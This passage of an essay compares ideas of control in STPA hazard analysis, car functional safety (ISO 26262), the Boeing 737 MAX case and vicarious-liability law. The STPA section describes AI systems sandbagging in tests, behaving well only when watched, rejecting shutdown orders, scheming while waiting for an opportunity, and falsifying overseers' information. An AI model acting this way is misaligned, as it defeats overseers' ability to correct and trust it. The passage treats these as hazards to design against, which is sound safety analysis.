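Finding an invariant set requires equations that describe the system, and designing a supervisor requires a full list of the system's events. An organisation that runs a hospital or an oil refinery has neither for its whole operation. In her account of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, kept the idea of enforcing limits but dropped the requirement for a complete mathematical model.

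Traditional safety analysis looks for components that might fail and estimates how likely each failure is. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes accidents that this approach would miss. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled on ferries, every device worked as designed, so none of the cars would start on arrival, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks could remove them.

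In STAMP, an accident happens because the controls on a system did not enforce its safety constraints. Component failures, bad design, bad management and weak regulation can all be reasons for this, and all count as problems of control. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) therefore defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints, whereas the traditional definition uses the probability and severity of failures.

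Each controller in STAMP, whether a person or a program, acts on a *process model*, a representation of the state of whatever it controls. Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Staff were warming up a reactor with ethylbenzene after replacing the catalyst. Tests had once shown that the two substances could not react, and everyone still believed this, but the composition of the catalyst had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The substances reacted and produced gas. An automatic system closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, and this trapped the gas. The operators thought the reactor was starting too slowly and added heat. The relief devices worked as designed, but the pressure rose too fast for them and the reactor exploded.

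### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method for finding such problems in advance. Its four steps might go as follows for the invoice agent.

1. The analysts list the losses to prevent and the *hazards*, the states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. An order to pay an unapproved account is a hazard even if the bank happens to catch it. Turning the hazard round gives the constraint that the agent must never order such a payment.
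2. They draw the *control structure*, which shows who can act on what and what feedback comes back. The clerk can suspend the agent and sees recent payments on a screen, the developer can update the model, and the bank can hold a payment.
3. They look for *unsafe control actions*. The clerk might fail to suspend the agent when necessary, suspend it when suppliers urgently need paying, suspend it after the bank has released the money, or end the suspension too early.
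4. They work out why each of these might happen. For example, the screen might show the supplier's name without the account number, so that a fraudulent payment looks normal.

STPA produces a list of ways a constraint could fail and requirements for preventing them, but it does not prove that the constraint holds. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the scenarios that the others found and many more. The best comparison that Leveson describes was at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, experts carried out a conventional hazard study and recommended 436 actions, but they missed a flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team less than half the size, with less than half the time and no knowledge of the fire, identified its causes. This is impressive, but it is only one plant, and Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific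 comparisons exist.

### STPA applied to AI

In December 2025, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues applied this framework to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They define loss of control as what has happened when a system that had controls now operates outside its safety constraints. Under this definition, the term covers modest accidents as well as the catastrophes it usually brings to mind.

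Barrett and colleagues study the simplest arrangement, in which people control a process that contains an AI system while it is in use. The people can change the AI's instructions, add safeguards, replace it or shut it down. They go through each part of this control loop and list what could go wrong. Many of their scenarios could happen even if the AI behaves normally. A company may depend on the system so heavily that nobody is willing to switch it off. It may also drop a safeguard because nothing has gone wrong yet, or react too slowly to a much faster machine.

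Other scenarios are specific to AI, and most concern the controller's process model. The developer may believe that training gave the system one goal when it has another that produces the same behaviour in tests. The system may have hidden some of its abilities during testing, so its safeguards are suited to a weaker system. It may recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Barrett and colleagues also consider a system that refuses a command because it correctly sees that obeying would be dangerous, and one that rejects a shutdown order by treating whoever gave the order as an impostor.

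They tried the framework on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to watch chats for bomb threats, and found it straightforward to apply. This test shows little about whether the framework finds hazards that other methods would miss, since they made up the case and did not compare methods. They acknowledge that the analysis doesn't yet cover groups of AI agents, systems that improve themselves or alter their own training, controllers that combine people and AI, or situations with no single controller. They also say that no hazard analysis can guarantee to find every hazard, and they leave open whether the approach would work for AI more capable than people.

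These are large exclusions in 2026, when companies run agents in teams and use them to develop new models. But Barrett and colleagues have a good reply to the worry that some systems may be impossible to control. Modelling such a system could show its designers that no effective control structure exists, which would be a reason not to build it.

### A disturbance that chooses its moment

The main objection to constraint enforcement is that its guarantee depends on an accurate model of the system and on disturbances staying within the assumed limit. At Moerdijk, the model was wrong. The assumed limit can also be wrong. If engineers set the tank's limit at 0.5 because they saw no larger disturbance in a year of measurements, a disturbance of 1.5 will make the tank overflow even though their proof is correct.

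Every safety argument rests on assumptions, and in this kind they are at least written down. Leveson recommends monitoring them, so a change in the catalyst would have triggered new tests. This seems good enough for rain, leaks and chemical reactions, which can surprise engineers but don't behave differently because an engineer is measuring them.

An AI system might hide its aims and wait for a good opportunity to pursue them, which researchers call *scheming*. It would then be a disturbance that chooses when to act. Suppose the tank's disturbance is equally likely to take any value between −1.5 and 1.5 at each step, and the pump always pushes the level back towards 5 as far as it can. Starting from 5, the tank will more likely than not stay within its limits for a billion steps. An opponent who picks 1.5 every time can make it overflow in nine steps. The opponent could also wait a billion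 steps before starting, and the tank's record until then would look excellent.

An opponent might also interfere with the measurements. If the gauge always reads 5, the pump stays off, and the tank overflows in eleven steps under disturbances of only 0.5, which the controller could otherwise have handled easily. Barrett and colleagues include this possibility too, as an AI that manipulates the information its overseers receive.

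The definition of an invariant set can account for an opponent, because it requires safety against *every* disturbance in the assumed range. If the controller's information is accurate, an opponent limited to that range can't make the system unsafe, however cunning or well timed its actions are. The range must therefore cover everything the AI system is able to do, not just what it has been seen to do. Suppose the bank refuses every payment to an account that is not on an approved list, and the agent can't edit the list. Then no order the agent gives will send money to any other account, whether the agent is honest, faulty or scheming. This still assumes that the agent can't break into the bank's software or trick an employee into changing the list, but such assumptions are easier to check than the aims of an AI model.

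The guarantee is also narrow, because the agent could still pay an approved supplier for goods that never arrived. A limit that prevented this would need reliable information about deliveries. Limits are much harder to define for an agent that does research or writes software, because nobody can list all safe programs the way a bank can list approved accounts.

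## Control by a human operator in functional safety

Unlike the pump in the water tank, which had to keep the level within its limits without help, a car with a fault usually has a driver, who may notice that it is pulling to the left and steer it back. How far designers may rely on the driver is a central question in *functional safety*. In *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, the car-safety engineer Monkhouse (2022) defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from faults in electronic hardware and software.

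The car industry's standard for functional safety is ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2011. In the standard, controllability is the ability of the people involved to prevent a particular harm by reacting in time. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for the American road safety regulator, notes that these people can include passengers and people near the car as well as the driver. This is *operator controllability*, and engineers grade it by how likely those people are to prevent the harm.

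A car can be fully controllable in Kalman's sense but hardly controllable in this one. If a fault pulls the steering hard to one side at 120 km/h, some sequence of steering and braking may keep the car on the road, and a rally driver might find it. Engineers who apply ISO 26262 want to know whether ordinary drivers would find it in time.

### How engineers rate a hazard

Engineers first list what a system could do wrong, such as steering by itself, and pair each malfunction with a driving situation, such as a motorway at high speed. They give each pair three ratings. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often cars are in that situation, not how often the fault occurs. Driving fast on a divided highway is rated E4 because it takes up more than 10% of driving time. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, and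 a higher number means the fault is harder to control.

The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut, which is to add the three numbers. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the total is lower, or any rating is zero, the hazard gets no integrity level and the company's ordinary quality management is enough.

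For a hazard that is both severe and frequent (S3 and E4), the level depends entirely on controllability:

| Class | Description | Drivers who can avoid the harm | Integrity level at S3, E4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all | None |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | D |

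The integrity level determines how rigorous the design and testing must be. According to *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), airbags that go off by themselves and some kinds of unwanted steering are level D, a failed brake light is level B, and the loss of both rear lights is level A. If a company can show that 99% of drivers would cope with a fault, rather than 85%, the required level drops by two. Because higher levels cost more to meet, companies have a strong incentive to be optimistic about how well drivers would cope.

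Used well, the concept leads to precise requirements. Monkhouse describes how engineers protect drivers from an engine controller that delivers too much power. The engineers know roughly how quickly a driver will lift off the accelerator and brake, so they can require, for example, that the car's acceleration never exceed what the driver asked for by more than 1.5 m/s² for longer than one second. A separate monitor compares the power requested with the power delivered and cuts the engine back when the difference grows too large, so that the driver can deal with any excess that remains.

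### From DRIVE to ISO 26262

Monkhouse traces this sense of controllability to the European DRIVE projects of the early 1990s, when car makers were replacing mechanical parts with programmable electronics and engineers needed a way to rank the faults. The DRIVE team ranked them by how likely the person in danger was to prevent the accident, using five categories from "nuisance only" to "uncontrollable". Ranking them by the worst possible outcome would have been of little use, because almost any fault can kill someone in bad enough circumstances. A later project, CAST, put some of these faults into a driving simulator and found that the results correlated with the ratings experts had given at their desks.

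The British government set up the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA) in the same period. Its 1994 guidelines included controllability in their method for assessing risk, and the committee behind ISO 26262 kept the idea, with a slightly different rating scheme. From 1998 to 2008, three European projects called RESPONSE worked on driver assistance systems, such as cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front, and produced a code of practice for them. According to EUCAR's *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022), technical limits and worries about liability had been delaying these products.

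ACEA's *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009), a later version of that document, allows a company to give its final proof of controllability by convening a panel of experts, testing the system on drivers who know nothing about it, or having the development team recommend approval directly. Only the test produces new evidence about drivers, and the direct recommendation comes from the people who built the system.

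Monkhouse accepts that expert ratings may seem unscientific, but defends them for conventional cars. The industry is old, its products have changed slowly, and drivers have used much the same wheel and pedals for a century. This defence is reasonable, but it gets weaker as the driver's job changes.

### How many drivers a test needs

Suppose a company wants to show that at least 90% of drivers can cope with a fault. It tries the fault on n drivers and passes the system only if every one of them copes. If the true share were exactly 90%, the probability that all n would cope is 0.9ⁿ. The company needs this probability to be below 5%, so that a system this poor would rarely pass. Since 0.9²⁸ is 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ is 0.047, it needs 29 drivers. Showing that at least 99% can cope takes 299 drivers by the same method.

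The usual test has only 20 drivers. If all of them cope, the company can be 95% confident that the true share of drivers who would cope is at least 0.05 to the power 1/20, or about 86%, which the industry usually quotes as 85%. That is below the 90% that defines C2. ISO 26262 nevertheless treats 20 successes out of 20 as suitable evidence for a C2 rating, and notes that a test for C1 may not be feasible because it would need so many people.

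These tests also often fail good systems. If 95% of drivers can cope, a test with 29 drivers will still fail the system 77% of the time. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains why a company can't extend a failed road test measured by distance, which is similar to adding more drivers here. Extending the test makes it more likely that an unsafe system will pass, so the company must start a new test and may have to modify the system.

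A company that planned from the start to allow one failure would need to test 46 drivers to show that 90% can handle the system. If it instead starts with the 29-driver test, which allows no failures, and extends it to 46 drivers only after seeing one failure, it has two chances to pass. A system that only 90% of drivers can handle would then pass about 7% of the time instead of less than 5%. Further extensions would raise that figure again.

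The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that the drivers resemble those who will use the car. Putting one driver through the same fault 29 times wouldn't give independent trials, because the driver is surprised only once. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that people took over faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. As for the second assumption, *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* describes the driver whom engineers have in mind as average, properly trained and in a suitable condition, but some drivers on real roads are exhausted.

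### Measuring a takeover

Deciding whether a driver has coped also takes some judgement. *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving* (Naujoks, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2018) describes a scale from 1 to 10 for trained raters who watch videos of drivers taking over from an automated system. A flawless takeover scores 1, and small lapses such as taking the wheel with one hand score 2 or 3. Driving errors such as braking too late score from 4 to 6, endangering someone scores from 7 to 9, and a collision, leaving the road or losing control of the vehicle scores 10.

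The raters rate the whole situation, not just the driver. If the system hands over so late that any driver would have to brake violently, the braking counts as an error even though the driver did everything possible. This seems right, since a fault isn't controllable just because nobody could have handled it better.

Naujoks and colleagues prefer this broad rating to reaction times, which can be misleading. They cite an experiment by Gold and others in which drivers who had more time reacted later but drove better, with gentler braking and steering. A driver who looks around before steering may be more in control than one who grabs the wheel immediately.

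### Bainbridge's ironies

Monkhouse finds that ISO 26262's ratings rest on three unstated assumptions: the driver is always part of the control loop, is fully aware of the surroundings, and will be able to manage if a failed system simply switches itself off. The last assumption can be contentious even in an ordinary car. In 2009, after reports of safety incidents in which the power steering of some Minis had failed, the manufacturer said drivers could steer perfectly safely without it. European rules did not oblige it to recall the cars.

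"Ironies of automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about operators of industrial plants, predates all of these standards and makes the best-known argument against relying on a person in this way. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, and then leave a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching a process in which almost nothing happens, and their skills fade without practice. The emergency in which they must take over is also likely to be harder than their former daily work, because designers automate the easy parts first.

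Monkhouse applies this to systems that nudge a car back when it drifts out of its lane. The driver who needs the nudge is probably distracted, and so is a poor backup if the system fails at that moment. The official British review *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems* describes a newer kind of system that can begin and complete a manoeuvre without driver input. The driver then does less but has the same legal responsibility.

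If Bainbridge is right, people will be worse as a backup than designers expect, but not necessarily useless. How much worse depends on the task, the warning and, above all, the time available. Researchers have measured this for drivers many times.

### How long drivers take

Becker and colleagues needed a driver reaction time for their study of automated lane centring, in which the car steers itself along the lane. One experiment they found suggested that a distracted driver begins to steer about 0.7 seconds after a warning. In other research, drivers took around ten seconds to return their attention properly to the road. At 70 mph (113 km/h), a car travels 22 metres in the shorter time and more than 300 metres in the longer one. Both figures can be right because a driver can begin to steer long before understanding what is going on.

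Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), asked drivers in a simulator to take back control without a deadline, and the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. These figures probably overstate how long people would need in an emergency, because nobody had a reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers take over faster when the situation is urgent and more slowly when they have been using a handheld device. But *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation*, a study of lane changing, reports increasing evidence that people drive worse after a transfer of control in a critical situation.

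A designer can't choose a time limit from the average alone. In *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation*, another simulator experiment, drivers had 45 seconds to take over at the end of an automated stretch of road but only 8 seconds after an unexpected event such as the loss of a sensor. Everyone in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment could have taken over within 45 seconds, but 8 seconds would have been too short for some. The designer can offer a long warning only for events that the car can predict.

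The clerk who watches the invoice agent is in the position Bainbridge described. ISO 26262 wouldn't apply, because it covers injuries and not lost money, but a company could borrow its method. It could insert a fraudulent payment without warning on an ordinary working day and record whether the clerk stops it before the bank releases the money. Twenty successes with twenty different clerks would support a claim that at least about 86% of clerks would stop such a payment. A test in which the clerks know that a fraud is coming would be very weak evidence of how they would perform on an ordinary day six months later. A misaligned agent might also wait until the clerk is away.

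### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has its own version of operator controllability. Since the late 1960s, test pilots have used the Cooper-Harper scale to rate how well an aircraft handles, and Monkhouse points out that the standard for aircraft software classifies failures partly by the crew's ability to cope with them. The Boeing 737 MAX is the most notorious case of manufacturers and regulators misjudging that ability. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

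Boeing had added a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave a false reading. The pilots could bring the nose back up, but MCAS then pushed it down again. Boeing had left the program out of the pilots' manual.

In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that a crew would recognise the unwanted movement and correct it. American certification guidance assumed that pilots would do this within four seconds. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had found the result "catastrophic". Boeing rated the failure in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, and kept the single sensor. As with a car,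 the designers required less of the machine because they expected a person to correct its failures.

One slow response is weak evidence about pilots in general, but it would have been enough to fail the system under the rule for a test with 20 drivers, which requires every driver to cope.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found another flaw in 2019. Boeing had tested crews' responses by moving the stabiliser in a simulator, without simulating the sensor failure that would cause the movement. It had in effect measured the controllability of an easier failure than the one on the real flights, where the false reading also made the control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the crews had to find one problem among several alarms.

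On the day before the Indonesian crash, a different crew had the same trouble in the same aircraft, responded correctly by switching off the motor that moved the stabiliser, and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also switched off the motor, but could not then move the stabiliser by hand. Like the number that doubles at every step, an aircraft in this condition can be recovered only from within a limited region, and it may leave that region while the crew are still working out what is wrong.

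### Forty-one specialists

In March 2017, Monkhouse and colleagues held a workshop on automated driving at a conference on functional safety. Forty-one specialists took part, mostly from car suppliers and universities. They spent about four hours in small groups discussing, among other things, whether controllability still made sense. The organisers then sorted what the participants had written into themes.

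The participants concluded that the current notion of controllability did not fit automated systems without change. They wanted it to cover other road users and the system itself, as well as the driver. Many also thought that once a person has handed over the driving, the car should not prompt them to take over again, particularly if safety depends on a quick and correct response. This would rule out Level 3 automation.

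The levels come from SAE International, an engineering body. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, but the driver must supervise. At Level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, and the driver must take over on request. At Level 4 the car needs no driver within set conditions, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere. Most of the workshop's comments favoured a simpler division that two other researchers had proposed, between driving that the person shares with the car and driving that the person delegates completely.

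The workshop is clearly flawed as evidence because it began with a talk on Bainbridge's paper and the hidden assumptions in ISO 26262, so the participants had heard the case against controllability before they discussed it. Their agreement still has some value, because they used the concept in their work and would have to replace it.

Becker and colleagues considered a lane-centring system that steers too little and lets the car leave the road. They rated this hazard ASIL B for a Level 2 system with an attentive driver. Because there had been several reports of drivers misusing such systems, they also rated it for an inattentive driver, and the result was ASIL D. The car, the fault and the crash are the same in both cases, so a manufacturer who claims ASIL B is also claiming that the customer will pay attention, and needs something in the car that keeps the customer attentive.

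For one hazard the driver's attention made no difference. A system that suddenly steers too much is level D even with an attentive driver.

### When the car has no driver

ISO 26262 gives no clear guidance on how to rate controllability at Levels 4 and 5, where the car might not have a steering wheel. Becker and colleagues therefore assumed the worst class, C3, throughout. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* also assigns C3 from Level 3 upwards, because the person in the car may be blind or may never have learned to drive. When controllability is fixed at C3, every hazard that is both severe and frequent is rated integrity level D, and the manufacturer can no longer use the driver to justify a less rigorous design.

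Switching off is no longer a safe response either, because a driverless car can't stop steering at 100 km/h. It has to reach a *minimal risk condition*, for instance by stopping on the hard shoulder. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) explains that the car therefore needs enough duplicate parts that no single fault prevents it from doing so. Parts reused from older models also need a new analysis, because their designers had counted on a driver. The requirement is now much closer to constraint enforcement than to operator controllability.

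*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the old concept but applying it to the vehicle. Instead of the probability that a driver reacts correctly, engineers would measure the probability that the car's own backup system reaches a safe state before the fault causes harm. The paper calls this *transferability* and grades it from T0, for a backup that takes over without interruption, to T3, for no usable backup. An engineer who claims a grade must report the type of fault, the driving conditions, the time allowed, the number of trials and a lower confidence limit on the success rate.

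The most useful part of their proposal is a comparison of the backup as designed with how it performs in a particular place. Suppose a car has duplicate brakes, steering and computers, and its designers claim T0. On a stretch of road where parked vehicles block the shoulder, the car can only stop in its lane, and tests support no more than T2. The gap is two grades, so Shinde and colleagues would treat the claim as invalid for that stretch unless the company changes the design or keeps the car off it.

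They also propose to measure *predictability*, meaning how well pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers can anticipate what the car will do. This measure includes other road users, as the workshop participants wanted. When nobody is driving, people outside the car may be the most able to avoid a collision, but only if they can tell that it is about to pull out.

However, using transferability to lower a hazard's rating would be circular. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) explains that engineers are supposed to rate a hazard as if the system had no internal safety mechanisms, and then use the rating to decide how good those mechanisms must be. A driver could count towards the rating because the driver was not part of the system, but the backup computer is part of it. A good backup would lower the integrity level, which determines how carefully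 engineers build the backup. Shinde and colleagues offer their grades as a supplement to the standard, and the grades work better as evidence that a finished design is safe than as a replacement for the C in the formula.

An automated car can also cause an accident when nothing has broken, for example if its software mistakes a lorry for a bridge. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the current edition of the part that contains the ratings, covers malfunctions but not poor performance by a system working as designed. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers that. ISO lists the 2018 edition as due for revision, but until a new one replaces it, engineers who rate driverless cars have to fill the gap themselves.

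### Authorising vehicles that nobody controls

In 2020, United Nations rules for the first time allowed a production car to do all the driving, in slow motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. The British Department for Transport's *Safe Use of Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS)* (2020) describes what happens when the system reaches its limits. It issues a *transition demand*, a signal for the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car carries out a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which may mean stopping in its lane.

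Under the UN rules, the driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond before that manoeuvre begins. Some of the people in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment would have missed this deadline, and the car would then have started the manoeuvre. Stopping in a lane of moving traffic is unsafe, however, and the Department asked for advice on how to encourage drivers to respond in time. It also asked how to protect drivers from unfair prosecution when the car stops for no good reason.

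Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle can be authorised as self-driving only if it can travel "autonomously", safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that the vehicle's own equipment controls it and that no individual is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. The government must set out safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". An authorised company is responsible for how the vehicle drives. In June 2025 the government said it planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

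The Act is an important precedent because it does not make human control a condition of deployment. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to drive without a human controller, and it must drive well enough. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations has been moving in a similar direction. It set June 2026 as its target for adopting a general regulation on automated driving, and the preparatory work centred on a *safety case* (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use), together with audits of the manufacturer, tests, and monitoring of vehicles on the road.

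People still have control under the Act, because they choose the roads, write the safety principles and can withdraw an authorisation. But this control is much slower than an operator's. None of these people can prevent a particular collision, which is what operator controllability was meant to allow.

Driving also has advantages that many uses of AI lack. Regulators can compare a new vehicle with decades of accident records, and the vehicle can nearly always reduce the danger by stopping. The company with the invoice agent is in a fairly similar position, because it knows how often its clerks used to pay the wrong account and can hold all payments for a day without much harm. For an agent that designs new AI models, it would be much harder to find a comparable record of careful and competent humans, or to say what safe state the agent could fall back to.

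## Control as a legal test for liability for another's acts

If a delivery driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the driver's employer as well as the driver. The employer has to pay even if it chose, trained and supervised the driver carefully. This is *vicarious liability*, which means liability for someone else's wrong without fault of one's own. It resembles the responsibility that Britain's Automated Vehicles Act places on companies for how their vehicles drive, but it is much older and comes from court decisions rather than legislation.

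Judges used to decide who counted as an employer by asking who had a *right of control*, the authority to direct how the work was done. They still consider this right but now rely on it much less.

### Two questions

The UK Supreme Court restated the modern English law in *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023). An injured person must show that the relationship between the defendant and the wrongdoer was employment or "akin to employment", and that the wrong was so closely connected with what the wrongdoer was authorised to do that a court can fairly regard it as done in the course of that work.

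These requirements exclude different cases. A householder is not liable when a plumber floods the flat downstairs, because the plumber is an *independent contractor*, someone in business on their own account. A delivery company is not liable when its driver, while on holiday, punches a stranger, because the punch has nothing to do with deliveries.

Control bears mainly on the relationship. Lord Burrows's judgment in BXB listed it as one of several features that might make a relationship akin to employment. The others include whether the worker is paid, how integral the work is to the organisation, whom it benefits, how people get and lose the role, and whether there is a hierarchy. Control was nearly the whole test in the nineteenth century.

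### Command over the manner of work

The control test goes back to *Yewens v Noakes* (1880), in which the owner of a building could avoid a tax if the man who lived there, a clerk on £150 a year, was the owner's servant. Lord Justice Bramwell defined a servant as a person subject to the master's command "as to the manner in which he shall do his work". A person who hires a contractor can choose the result, such as a wall two metres high, but a master can also tell a servant how to lay the bricks.

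The definition was hard to apply when two firms each had some authority over the same worker. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins and Griffith (Liverpool) Ltd* (1946), a harbour board hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, who load and unload ships. The driver negligently injured another worker with the crane. The stevedores could tell the driver what to lift, but not how to work the crane. The board had engaged him, paid him and could dismiss him, although the hire contract described him as the stevedores' employee.

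The House of Lords held the board liable. An employer who lends out a worker normally stays responsible for the worker's negligence unless the employer meets the heavy burden of proving that the hirer had authority over how the worker did the negligent act. The wording of the hire contract was not enough to prove this. The Lords added that if the hirer had this authority, it did not matter whether the hirer used it on that occasion.

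The crane driver had testified, "I take no orders from anybody." This would have alarmed an engineer asking whether anyone was controlling the crane, but the Lords took it to mean only that the driver was a skilled man who did the job in his own way.

A later case, *White & Anor v Troutbeck SA* (2013), went further. Two caretakers looked after a small estate in Surrey whose owners, according to *Employment Status* (English, 2013), visited once or twice a year. The caretakers had no fixed hours, and an employment tribunal decided that they were not employees. The Employment Appeal Tribunal overturned that decision. The owners had given up day-to-day control, but the test was whether they had kept a sufficient right to control what the caretakers did.

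An unused right of control is worth counting because otherwise an employer could escape liability by ceasing to supervise, which would also make accidents more likely. Lord Justice Denning also argued in 1955 that a firm able to tell a borrowed labourer the right way to do a job should be liable when he does it the wrong way. But the right alone does very little to prevent harm. If one of the caretakers had let a bonfire get out of hand in February, the absent owners could not have used their right to order it put out, because they would not have known it was burning.

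### Employees whom nobody can instruct

Bramwell's definition suits a master who knows the trade at least as well as the servant, but it suits a hospital badly. Until the 1940s, English lawyers generally thought that a hospital was not liable for the professional mistakes of its doctors and nurses, because its managers could not tell them how to treat a patient.

The Court of Appeal rejected that view in *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951). Mr Cassidy went into hospital for an operation on two stiff fingers and came out with four stiff fingers and a useless hand. The court held the hospital authorities liable for the negligence of the doctors they employed. Denning accepted that the authorities often knew too little to control how their staff worked, but he thought they were liable because they had chosen the staff and could dismiss them. The power to dismiss is also a kind of control,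 but it works slowly. It may lead surgeons to take more care, and it allows an authority to remove a bad surgeon before the next operation, but it does not let the authority direct what a surgeon does during an operation.

Denning also argued that a hospital that accepts a patient takes on its own duty to treat the patient carefully. Since it has "no hands to hold the surgeon's knife", it can perform that duty only through its staff. This makes the hospital liable for failing in its own duty rather than for someone else's wrong. Australian courts have recently returned to this idea.

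By 1968, control had become one requirement among several. In *Ready Mixed Concrete*, a company paid Mr Latimer to deliver its concrete in a lorry that he was buying on hire purchase. He had to paint the lorry in the company's colours, wear its uniform and carry out reasonable orders as if he were an employee. But he had to maintain the lorry at his own expense, and he could hire a substitute driver. The government claimed that the company owed national insurance contributions for him as an employee.

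Mr Justice MacKenna set out three conditions for a contract of employment:

1. The worker agrees to provide their own work and skill in return for pay.
2. The worker agrees to be under the other party's control to a sufficient degree.
3. The rest of the contract is consistent with employment.

MacKenna took control to include the power to decide what the worker does, how, by what means, when and where. The company had a great deal of this power over Latimer, but Latimer owned the main piece of equipment and bore the financial risk, so MacKenna held that Latimer was running a small business of his own.

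The meaning of control was changing too. In *The Catholic Child Welfare Society and others v Various Claimants* (2012), usually called the Christian Brothers case, Lord Phillips observed that many employees have skills that nobody else in the company could direct. In his view, control now means the power to tell employees which work to do, even if nobody can tell them how to do it. This is almost the reverse of Bramwell's definition. The stevedores in *Mersey Docks* could direct what the crane driver did but not how he did it, so the Lords held that they were not responsible for him.

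The UK Supreme Court still treats "a sufficient degree of control" as a critical element of employment. It confirmed this in *Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs v Professional Game Match Officials* (2024), a tax case about part-time football referees. The company that engaged the referees could not overrule them during a match, but it could set rules for their conduct and impose sanctions afterwards. The court held that a framework of this kind could give the company sufficient control, even during a match, and sent the case back to a tribunal to decide whether the referees were employees.

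### The American Restatements

American courts use similar tests. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which do not bind courts but strongly influence them. Its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) defines an agent as a person who has agreed to act on behalf of someone else, the principal, and subject to the principal's control. Section 7.07 defines an employee as an agent whose principal "controls or has the right to control the manner and means" of the agent's work. Whether an AI system could be an agent is a separate question.

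The older *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958) used the word "servant" and gave courts a list of ten matters to consider. They appear in section 220:

- how much control the agreement allows the employer over the details of the work
- whether the worker has a distinct occupation or business
- whether people in that area usually do such work under direction or as unsupervised specialists
- how much skill the work requires
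- who supplies the tools and the place of work
- how long the job lasts
- whether payment is by time or by the job
- whether the work is part of the employer's regular business
- whether the two parties believe that they are master and servant
- whether the employer is in business at all

The Restatement assigns no weights to these matters. Under its commentary, very slight control can be enough to make someone a servant. A full-time cook, for example, is a servant even if everyone understands that the employer will never interfere with the cooking.

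A list of factors without weights gives judges a lot of freedom. In 2009, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. decided that some FedEx delivery drivers were independent contractors, mainly because they could hire others and sell their routes. In 2014, another federal appeals court decided that FedEx drivers in California were employees, mainly because FedEx controlled many details of their work. The cases involved somewhat different laws, and neither was about an injured stranger. But the working arrangements were much the same, and both courts applied tests derived from the common law's idea of control.

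### Relationships like employment

English judges extended vicarious liability beyond employment chiefly because of claims for the sexual abuse of children. The Christian Brothers were members of a Catholic order who lived and taught in a residential school. They were unpaid and were bound to the order by vows rather than contracts. The Supreme Court nevertheless held in 2012 that their relationship with it was akin to employment, because the order had a hierarchy, it directed the brothers to teach, their teaching served its mission, and its rules governed their conduct as teachers.

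In *Barclays Bank plc v Various Claimants* (2020), the Supreme Court declined to extend vicarious liability further. Between 1968 and about 1984, the bank had sent job applicants to a Dr Bates for medical examinations at his home. After his death, 126 people alleged that he had sexually assaulted them there. The bank had arranged the appointments and given him a form to fill in. The Court of Appeal had held the bank liable, and Williams (2020) reports that it stressed how far the bank had specified the kind of examination.

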